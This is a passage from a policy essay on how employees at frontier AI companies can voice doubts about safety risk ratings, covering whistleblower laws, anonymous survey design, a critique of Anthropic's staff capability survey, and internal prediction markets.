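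For either kind of report, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or violation. The employee can be wrong, as long as a reasonable person who knew the same facts could have believed the same thing. The report must also go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. A journalist is not a federal authority, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubts whether a member of Congress counts as one.

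### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. An employee using this channel needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or violation of the kinds described above. This standard is easier to meet than reasonable cause, which depends on the evidence for the belief as well as its sincerity.

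LawAI explains that an employee who reports sincerely but without reasonable cause meets the lower standard for using the channel, but has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. The act does not expressly stop the company from trying to identify them, which is easier when few employees have access to the channel.

The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. If the report is anonymous, the company needs a two-way messaging system to do this. It must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting a permanent workplace notice or giving them a written notice each year. A doubt that meets the good-faith test should therefore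 reach the board, though the board does not have to change the rating.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden would matter in a case with mixed motives, such as the one Aschenbrenner describes. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether other employees would otherwise be too frightened to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order.

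The financial remedies are less certain. A winning employee can recover legal fees, but Luskin objects that the act does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. LawAI expects damages to be available under existing law, and the act preserves other remedies. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the threat of a lawsuit matters far more than the fine.

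From January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. If it includes totals, the public could learn how many insiders had raised concerns without learning the facts behind those concerns.

### When a safety claim itself breaks the law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects all employees, including those outside SB 53's covered group, but only when they report a suspected legal violation. The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties" (text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, 2026), so a company cannot argue that an evaluator's report is unprotected because making it was part of the job. In *Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient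 already knew about the violation.

Before 2026, section 1102.5 did little to protect someone who doubted a safety claim, because an overly optimistic claim usually broke no law. SB 53 changed this by forbidding frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI observes that employees can, for the first time, report such statements to the authorities with legal protection.

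However, the ban exempts any statement that was sincere and reasonable when the company made it. An employee who wants to report a misleading rating therefore needs reasonable cause to believe both that the rating was misleading and that the company either didn't sincerely hold it or had no reasonable basis for it. An employee who knows that managers honestly read ambiguous results optimistically has little ground for alleging a violation, but has much better grounds if the managers left out a test that pointed the other way.

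### Other states, Congress and the EU

New York removed its protections for AI staff before they took effect. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the company or the state's attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 deleted the whole section containing these protections. The rest of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

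New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, partly fills the gap and is in some respects better than SB 53. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of anything the person reasonably believes to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public authority, a person must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer.

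Illinois's new frontier AI law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors as going beyond California's. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same wording as SB 53, including the split between reasonable cause and good faith. It is weaker in one way, because its whistleblower section lacks California's rules on legal fees, burden of proof and court orders, and the act creates no private right to sue.

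The more important protection in Illinois comes from the state's general Whistleblower Act. It covers any employee who has a "good faith belief" that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger and reports it to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. Until 2025 the standard was reasonable cause. The National Law Review suggested that the change might make claims easier but noted that no Illinois court had yet defined the new standard. The 2026 AI law adds protection for good-faith reports that a company has violated the AI law itself. These laws protect only employees governed by Illinois law, and most frontier developers are based in California.

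No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody had broken the law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, could move the case to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The bill would also override agreements to settle such disputes in private arbitration, which SB 53 permits, according to Luskin.

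Luskin describes the bill as requiring only good faith. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes a reasonable-belief standard, which is closer to the bill's wording. The article also discusses a version in the annual defence bill and related provisions in the proposed Great American AI Act. Congress had passed none of them when the article appeared.

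The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. Its examples of retaliation include withheld promotions, poor performance reviews and changes of duties. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for its action.

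EU law also gives doubters more to report. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an evaluator who thinks the company's assessment was careless can report a suspected breach of that duty. California's law mainly requires a company to write, publish and follow its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework may break no rule. But the directive works through EU countries' national laws, and an employee in San Francisco cannot count on its protection. Ganz and Koch nonetheless suggest that if no American authority has comparable expertise, US insiders might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel.

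### Reasonable cause or good faith

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter without charge, would have preferred SB 53 to protect anyone who reports in good faith. He told TIME that uncertainty about what the law protects could discourage employees from coming forward. A good-faith standard would be clearer to employees because they know whether their belief is sincere but can only guess whether a judge would find it reasonable.

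Uncertainty about whether the law protects a report can be expensive for an employee. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares at stake and sees a 10% chance that the company will identify them and take the shares away. If they see a 50% chance that a court would restore the shares, the expected cost of reporting is 0.10 × 0.50 × $2 million, or $100,000. If a clearer standard raised the chance of protection to 90%, the expected cost would fall to $20,000. The uncertainty is worse in AI because experts disagree about what the evidence shows and there are few past disasters to judge a fear against.

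Employers can reply that a sincere belief may still be baseless, and that investigating it takes time away from stronger evidence. Suppose a reasonable-cause standard produces ten sound reports and ten mistaken ones, while a good-faith standard produces 15 sound and 60 mistaken. Investigators would have to examine 55 more reports to find five more real problems. The extra work would be worthwhile if one of those five reports prevented a catastrophe, but it may be too much for an office with a single AI specialist. A good-faith standard could also tempt an employee who expects to be dismissed to file a weak report first, then call the dismissal retaliation.

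Employees' reports usually contain company secrets. LawAI suggests protecting these by limiting who may receive reports, for instance to a government office that can handle sensitive information, while keeping a good-faith standard for the employee's belief. This seems the better compromise, because an untrustworthy recipient can leak a secret however strong the employee's grounds for reporting it.

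Not all campaigners want to go as far as Lessig. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)'s *Some Thoughts on SB 53* asked for good-faith protection, which would go further than reasonable cause, but AIWI's later *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends a reasonable-belief standard. The practical difference may also be smaller than the argument implies, because a judge deciding whether a belief was sincere will look at the reasons for it.

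### An evaluator who thinks "very low" is wrong

Suppose an evaluator at a large California developer has read all the evidence behind a published risk rating of "very low" and would have chosen "moderate", but knows of no hidden result or broken promise. If the evaluator tells a manager or the Attorney General only that the rating is too low, SB 53 probably does not protect them. The law protects the disclosure of information that shows a specific danger, and the evaluator has given only an opinion. Leaving out the facts behind that opinion protects the company's secrets, but it also leaves out the information the law requires.

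The table compares that bare doubt with two fuller reports. In one, the evaluator explains how the model could give expert help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. In the other, the evaluator has evidence that the company knowingly omitted a result that contradicted its public claim. Each report goes to a recipient the law allows. The table's answers are inferences from the legal texts, not court rulings.

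| Law and its status in December 2026 | Bare doubt about the rating | Specific danger, no known violation | Misleading public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Unlikely | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes |
| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | No | No | Yes |
| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, if it breaks a law or conceals a danger |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, in force, with AI additions from January 2027 | Possible, if the evaluator sincerely believes in a specific danger | Yes | Yes, expressly from January 2027 |
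| EU directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Only if it suggests a breach, such as a careless risk assessment | Probably, as a suspected failure to reduce the risk | Only if the claim breaches EU law |

The California evaluator would therefore be safer giving an authorised recipient more detail: which results are worrying, how they could lead to mass harm, and why the safeguards might fail. A dated written report would also make it harder for the company to deny that it knew of the concern. If the evaluator cannot describe a specific danger, the anonymous internal process may still accept a sincere concern, but the evaluator's protection would then depend mostly on the company not finding out who sent it.

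None of the US statutes in the table protects an evaluator who states the same doubt publicly, even without revealing secrets. An employee who answers a public survey about a safety claim must therefore rely on anonymity or the company's permission.

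## Anonymous surveys of staff

An employee who publicly calls a risk rating too low has little legal protection, but a published total such as "60 of 150 staff think the rating is too low" names nobody. A survey can therefore reveal doubts that few employees would express under their own names. The protection depends on who can link an answer to a name. To judge how far to trust the result, outsiders need to know who answered and how the organiser asked the questions.

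### Anonymous, confidential and internal surveys

In an anonymous survey, nobody, including the organiser, can connect an answer with the person who gave it. In a confidential survey, the organiser can make the connection but promises not to reveal it. Many company surveys are merely internal, meaning managers ask staff for their views and may know who said what. Employees can't always tell which kind they are answering, since an invitation marked "anonymous" may contain a personal link that records who clicked it.

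*AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 report by the think tank IST, used a confidential survey of people with experience in the US government. IST published only totals and some unattributed quotations. Quotations are riskier than totals because a colleague may recognise the respondent's phrasing.

The organiser of a confidential survey promises not to reveal who responded, but may be unable to keep that promise. Someone could steal the file of names or obtain it through a court order, and if the organiser is the employer, the people holding the file may also decide promotions. An anonymous survey avoids these risks because there is no such file. But the organiser then finds it harder to check that respondents work at the company, and cannot ask them afterwards what they meant.

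### How published totals can identify people

Survey results for small groups can reveal individual answers even when names are removed. If all four members of a team say a rating is too low, publishing the team's result reveals what each of them said. If three of the four say so, the one who disagreed knows how the other three answered.

Small groups often come from cross-tabulation, which means breaking results down by several characteristics at once. Dividing 72 researchers by six teams, three lengths of service and two offices creates 36 groups with an average of two people each, and some will contain only one person.

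Comparing successive averages can also expose one person's answer. Imagine a team of ten who rate their concern from 1 to 5 every month. In May the average is 3.0, so the scores add up to 30. A researcher joins, and in June the average for 11 people is 3.18, so the scores add up to 35. Unless somebody else has changed their score, the newcomer answered 5.

The usual defence is to set a minimum group size, say ten responses, and publish nothing about smaller groups. This would protect the team of four and nearly all of the 36 small groups. Readers can still work out some small groups' answers by subtraction. If 12 of 40 staff doubt the rating, and so do 10 of the 37 engineers, then two of the three people who are not engineers must doubt it. The organiser therefore has to withhold the engineers' result as well, or round the figures. Rounding the monthly averages to the nearest half point would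 give 3.0 both times and hide the newcomer's answer.

Minimum group sizes can obscure the views of the people who know most about a danger, because they are often a small group. If four people ran the worrying experiment, the survey can only report their answers combined with those of colleagues who know less. A minimum size also doesn't protect anonymity when a large group is unanimous, since reporting that all 50 people agreed reveals how each of them answered.

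### Randomised response

Randomised response prevents even the survey's organiser from knowing what any one employee believes. Stanley Warner published the first version in 1965, and a later variant uses two coin tosses. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering the question "Do you think the published rating is too low?" On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Anyone who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether it was the employee's true answer or the result of the second toss.

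The organiser can still estimate how many people have doubts, because the coins behave predictably. If π is the true share of doubters, then

P(yes) = ½ × π + ½ × ½ = π/2 + ¼, so π = 2 × (P(yes) − ¼).

If 40% of respondents say yes, the estimate is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30%. With 200 respondents, 80 said yes. About 100 answered by coin toss, and about 50 of those said yes. The remaining 30 or so yeses came from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, or about 30% of them.

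The price is precision. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

2 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%. An ordinary survey of 200 people would have a standard error of just over 3 points, and the coin version would need more than 900 respondents to match it. Even if the 200 are the company's entire research staff, the coins alone contribute a standard error of 6 points. With 16 respondents the standard error would be 24 points, which makes the method useless for a small team.

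The protection is also partial. A doubter says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. A manager who thought there was a 30% chance that an employee had doubts should raise that estimate to 56% after seeing that employee answer yes. If the company repeats the survey every quarter and the same person flips new coins each time and says yes three times, the estimate reaches 92%. Employees can prevent this by repeating their first answer for as long as their opinion stays the same.

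Some people will refuse to say "yes" when they don't mean it, especially to a question about their employer. If 20 of the 200 respondents always say "no", regardless of the coins, a true share of 30% will look like 22%. Staff must also toss their own coins, because if a website does it for them, its operator can record the result.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

The best-documented staff survey behind a safety claim had none of these protections. Anthropic designed it to measure what a model could do, not to collect dissent, but the way the company handled the answers turned an initial disagreement into apparent unanimity.

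In February 2026, Anthropic needed to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a fuller case that the model was safe. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer useful evidence. The company therefore relied mainly on 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was a better than even chance that the model could replace such a researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it.

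Earlier surveys focused on heavy users of the models. This time the company included people in maintenance and general research roles, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people with little experience of a model are poor judges of it.

Eleven of the 16 said that replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

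The model's system card gave both the original split and the final count of zero out of 16. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote only that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold, and rated the risk from automated research as very low. Readers had to check the system card to learn that almost a third of respondents had first answered otherwise.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, made its strongest criticism of the answer options. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw no chance. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it without prompting, they might all have put the chance at 40%, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

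The framing also favored ruling the capability out. The survey's title included the name of the safety level at stake, and staff read in the first line that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor fault but thought it could plausibly have led staff to understate what the model could do.

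METR also worried about the follow-up, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Contacting only the dissenters creates a bias even without pressure. Suppose 30 of 100 staff think that a model meets a threshold, and one in ten on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is 34 yeses, of which 7 are mistakes. If the company contacts only the people who answered yes and corrects their mistakes, the count falls to 27, because it never contacts the three people who meant yes but answered no. Contacting all 100 would have produced the correct total of 30.

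One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would have been accurate to report that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

The small sample was another weakness. If 17% of all technical staff had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about one time in 20.

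METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In its early 2025 experiment, software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Anthropic's 16 respondents gave estimates of their productivity gains from the model that ranged from 30% to 700%. This objection applies less to a survey of whether staff accept a risk rating, because people usually know their own opinions. But to judge whether the rating is correct, a reader still has to consider how well founded those opinions are.

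Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

METR expected Anthropic to revise its report to state that one respondent had never directly answered, and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", the word staff had seen in the question. METR wrote a second version of its review assuming both changes, but advised readers to use the first version. Rewording the report could correct the count, but it could not show how the 16 would have answered if the form had offered them a lower number.

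### Later surveys at Anthropic

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of further work. The company suspected a "clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, as it had the previous time, but published the first answers without holding one. These five people were 28% of those surveyed, close to the 31% who had initially dissented over the earlier model.

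This survey was better reported, but it mattered less, because Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold mainly from its own daily experience of using the model. The officer responsible for the safety policy made the judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Outsiders cannot check those conversations the way they can check a published count. The company also said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

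Anthropic can reach far more than 18 people. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview had increased their output. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the median answer was fourfold, which the company considered somewhat too high. METR describes this as a poll on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Depending on the settings, such a poll can show everyone who voted for what. For a separate study, Anthropic recruited 132 engineers and researchers through internal channels and direct outreach.

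Anthropic could have asked the same people whether they believed its latest risk rating. Outsiders can also question staff if the company agrees. For its November 2026 assessment, METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### Surveys from outside the company

An outside organiser has no power over anyone's career, but has to find employees and check that they really work for the companies. AIWI invites staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to complete a core survey, which takes about five minutes, and an optional longer one. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. The ethics board of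 Coventry University, AIWI's partner in the project, approved the structure and questions.

AIWI promises "no IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection", but it also says in its FAQ that it checks for false respondents partly by monitoring "metadata on survey completion" and inconsistent patterns of navigation. Metadata here means information about how someone filled in the form, such as when they started and how long they took. The two statements conflict as written. AIWI may mean only that it does not collect identifying data, but timing can help identify someone when combined with other records. If an employer's network log shows that one laptop visited the survey site at 14:07, a response started at 14:07 is easy to match to it. AIWI reduces this risk by telling people to use a personal device and a private network, but it would do better to state exactly what it records and when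 it deletes those records.

For people who want to book an interview, AIWI suggests that Google users create an alias by adding "+survey" to their username. The alias still contains the original address, so anyone who reads it can see whose it is. AIWI's other suggestions, such as Apple's service for generating random forwarding addresses, do hide the name.

AIWI has other ways to spot impostors. It recruits through particular channels, for a first indication of who is responding. It also asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer, and checks the finished data for contradictions. These checks would stop someone responding as a prank more reliably than a former employee with a grudge, who knows the same trivia.

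AIWI has promised to publish a report, but no full results appear to be public yet. The results will describe barriers to speaking up across the industry. AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies, so readers are unlikely to learn from the survey whether any one developer's staff believe its risk rating.

If a survey does little to verify where its respondents work, even a striking result can be almost meaningless. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. "AI worker" might describe someone who tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, or someone who installs chatbots for a retailer. People can also lie about their jobs. If 30 of 100 respondents are impostors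 who all say yes, and 14 of the 70 real employees also say yes, the survey will report 44% when the true figure for employees is 20%. Without proof of where the respondents work, the 82% figure is not evidence about frontier developers.

Even if every respondent is a real employee, a survey can mislead when most staff don't respond. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it warned that its results plausibly had significant selection bias. In a survey about safety, this bias could overstate or understate doubt. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff doubt a safety rating. If 15% of the doubters respond but only 5% of the others do, doubters make up 43% of the responses. If doubters are afraid to respond and the rates are reversed, they make up 8%.

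Two organisations can divide the work of a survey so that they verify employment without learning who gave which answer. One checks that a person works at the company and issues a single-use code, and the other collects answers that come with a valid code. Neither can connect a name with an answer unless they combine their records. A cryptographic method called a blind signature removes that risk. The checker signs a code without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The checker can later recognise its signature but cannot tell whose envelope the paper came from. Employees would still need to avoid work devices, since the code doesn't hide their network traffic.

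### A questionnaire that avoids these faults

The questionnaire below is for staff who have access to their company's risk report. It is written for a company that has rated the risk of sabotage by its released models as "low".

| Question | Answers offered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version of the risk report have you read? | Full; lightly redacted; public; none | Separates informed doubts from general unease |
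| 2. What do you think of the "low" rating? | Much too low; slightly too low; about right; slightly too high; much too high; cannot judge | Gives equal room to disagreement in both directions |
| 3. How likely are the released models to contribute substantially to a catastrophe through sabotage in the next 12 months? | Below 0.1%; 0.1–1%; 1–10%; 10–50%; above 50%; cannot judge | Distinguishes a small risk from one just under 50% |
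| 4. Of every ten colleagues who have read the full report, how many would call the rating too low? | 0 to 10; cannot judge | Shows whether staff misjudge one another's views |
| 5. If you thought a rating was too low, would you tell your manager? | Yes; no; unsure | Shows how much silence inside the company is worth as evidence |

The form should define "catastrophe" as the risk report does, so that everyone answers about the same threshold. It has no space for comments and does not mention unreleased models or particular tests, because any of these could reveal secrets. Answers to questions 2 and 3 can be checked against each other, since somebody who calls the rating much too low but puts the probability below 0.1% has probably misunderstood one of the questions. METR used similar checks in its survey of technical workers and removed 10 of 359 respondents, mostly for impossible or contradictory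 answers. The organiser should set rules for excluding responses before seeing any results, and apply them equally to worried and unworried staff.

Question 4 would reveal pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their colleagues think. For example, 40% of staff might call the rating too low, while the typical guess was that only 10% would.

The organiser should invite everyone who can read the full report, which at Anthropic means at least 200 people. It should test the wording on a few staff beforehand, so that nobody needs to contact respondents afterwards. Breaking results down only by the answer to question 1, with at least ten people in each group, would make it hard to identify anyone. With 200 people and single-use codes, coin tosses would reduce precision too much to justify the extra protection, unless staff distrust the organiser too much to answer honestly without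 them.

The published results should include the number of people invited, the number who responded and the count for every answer. "Cannot judge" and blank answers should be listed separately and never counted as agreement with the company. If 150 of 200 people respond and 60 call the rating too low, readers can work out that between 30% and 55% of all 200 hold that view, depending on what the 50 who did not respond think.

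An outside body should run the survey with the company's written consent. Staff would then not have to worry that answering breaches their contracts, and the organiser would have a reliable list of who is eligible. An evaluator such as METR could run it and already handles confidential material from developers, but it has a conflict of interest because it depends on those developers for access. A university research group without such ties would be more independent, though it would need help writing questions that specialists find precise.

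The agreement must also settle who controls publication. Anthropic had the power to veto METR's review of the February report, although it let METR publish without redactions, and METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information in future. A survey needs a stricter rule, under which the company could inspect the questions in advance for secrets but could not withhold or delay the totals once staff have answered.

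The company should also commit, before the survey, to how it will respond to the results. Anthropic did not set a number of yes answers that would have changed its conclusion about Opus 4.6, so it had to decide what the five dissenting answers meant after seeing them. A company could promise to reply publicly in writing if more than a quarter of the people who have read the full report call a rating too low. If the company refuses to allow a survey, an outside group can still run one, as AIWI does, but the results will be weaker evidence because the group cannot invite everyone or fully verify who responds.

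## Internal betting markets on safety claims

In an internal betting market, staff who are more confident can stake more, whereas a survey gives every answer the same weight. If a contract pays $1 when a stated event happens and trades at $0.60, people commonly read the price as a 60% chance of the event, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. An employee who thinks the chance is 80% can expect to gain 20 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. One who thinks it is 40% can expect to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. Staff can therefore move the price by acting on their private beliefs, without having to give reasons.

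### How trades set the price

On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller, but a company market may have only a dozen traders, who are rarely online at the same time. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, write that people also have a reason not to post offers in such a market, because an offer reveals what they know and will probably earn them nothing. The usual solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone.

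Many companies have used a market maker based on the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Suppose each "yes" share pays 1 point if the event happens, and each "no" share pays 1 point if it doesn't. The program counts the shares that traders hold, Y and N, and calculates

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

A trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The price of the next "yes" share is

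p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The sponsor chooses the liquidity, b, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price. With b = 100 and no shares sold, C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 0.50. If an employee buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4. The employee pays the difference, about 28 points, and the price rises to about 0.62. The shares pay 50 points if the event happens, for a profit of about 22, and nothing if it doesn't, so the employee loses the 28. Someone who puts the chance at 62% should stop buying then, because the next share would cost more than they think it is worth.

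The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about 69 points. The loss approaches this limit if traders push the price almost to 1 and the event happens, or almost to 0 and it doesn't. The sponsor accepts this possible loss in exchange for the information.

With b = 10, five shares would move the price as far as 50 did before, and the sponsor would risk only 7 points, but a single careless trade could swing the price. With b = 1,000, a small group might run out of points before the price reflected what they knew. *Optimizing the liquidity parameter of logarithmic market scoring rules prediction markets* (2018) finds that for each number of traders, one value of b makes the price settle fastest.

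A price of 0.62 could come from one employee's purchase or from hundreds of trades among 30 people. A company that publishes a price should therefore also publish the number of traders.

### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the most detailed evidence, from trading at three large companies. Cowgill helped start Google's market while he worked there. The working paper names the third company as Koch Industries, a producer of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials, but the journal version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls it "Firm X".

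| | Google, 2005–2007 | Ford, 2010 | Koch, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 1,465; open to all staff | 902; only staff with relevant expertise | 57 of 58 invited staff |
| Main questions | Would the company meet its quarterly goals? | How many cars would it sell each week? Would focus groups like a new feature? | Commodity prices, economic data, politics |
| Reward | Raffle for $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
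| Mean squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so large misses count heavily. The Ford comparison is the most demanding because the rival forecasts came from the company's own specialists and Ford used them to plan production. But it covers only 78 forecasts, and its p-value of 0.104 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. At Google and Koch, the "experts" had only chosen the ranges or thresholds that people would bet on, and may not have tried as hard.

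Ford's markets on new features did badly. During the 15 days that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study, traders overpriced features that had only lukewarm support among staff. Those features apparently never drew the required interest in focus groups.

Traders in Google's internal betting markets were too optimistic, pricing outcomes that were good for the company roughly 10 percentage points too high. The bias was strongest on whether projects would finish on time, which employees could influence, and was absent or reversed for outside news. Members of a project's team and their friends tended to bet on the optimistic side. They may have wanted to impress managers or sincerely overrated their colleagues. Mood also affected prices, since good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher on days when Google's share price rose by 2%.

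This optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the Google sample. Experienced traders bet against it and made money, while people who traded badly tended to drop out. Koch's traders, who bet only on events outside the company, showed almost no bias from the start.

For safety claims, these results favor contracts on what outsiders will do over contracts on the company's own work. The people who built a model's safeguards resemble Google's project teams, so a market on whether those safeguards will hold could make a risk look smaller than informed staff believe it is. Staff at a company that publishes a risk report every few months would also get far less practice than Google's traders, who had more than two years of settled bets to learn from.

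*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another made similar trades. Twenty traders from one safety team may therefore provide much less independent evidence than twenty who work apart.

### Why companies closed their markets

Managers sometimes acted on the prices. At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters to hire a leader for an important project, and that traders in the internal market had predicted this. The executive then described changes to the search, and Google made the hire that quarter. Ford decided against an in-car vacuum and a branded bicycle carrier partly because of its traders' forecasts.

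Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or limited a market after it had forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a well-known debacle. They suggest that executives may dislike an early measure of a project's failure that others can use to judge them, or may already know about the trouble and not want to discourage the rest of the staff.

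A forecast can also create a legal problem. If a market shows that an important product is likely to fail, everyone who sees the price may hold material non-public information, where "material" means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said in *My Conversation with Hal Varian* (Cowen 2019) that the company most wanted forecasts on matters too sensitive for a market. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Play money doesn't solve the legal problem, because the price reveals as much as it would in a cash market.

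Google's first internal prediction market wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Employees started another in 2020. In *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, Schwarz and Taylor (2021) reported that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions by December 2021, and described the forecasts as fairly accurate. But the employees who spoke to the column's author had seen no sign that executives paid much attention to the forecasts.

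Kubinec's *Prediction markets* relays a report that Google and Anthropic have both built internal play-money markets on questions such as when a team will finish a project. No AI company is publicly known to have run one on its own safety claims.

### Contracts that settle soon

A market on whether an AI model will cause a catastrophe seems the most direct test of a safety claim. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, shows how to word such a contract precisely by specifying a condition, an outcome with a severity threshold, a deadline, a geographic scope and the part the model must have played. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access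 to the model as a substantial cause.

Even with precise wording, this isn't a useful bet. Suppose the price is 0.001 and an employee thinks the true chance is 2%. With b = 100, the employee would pay about 2 points for 300 "yes" shares. Even if the employee is right about the chance, they will lose those points 98 times out of 100 and look like a poor forecaster. The other two times, they will win 300 points during a disaster. If the contract were on human extinction, nobody could collect, so a "yes" share would be worthless however likely the event was.

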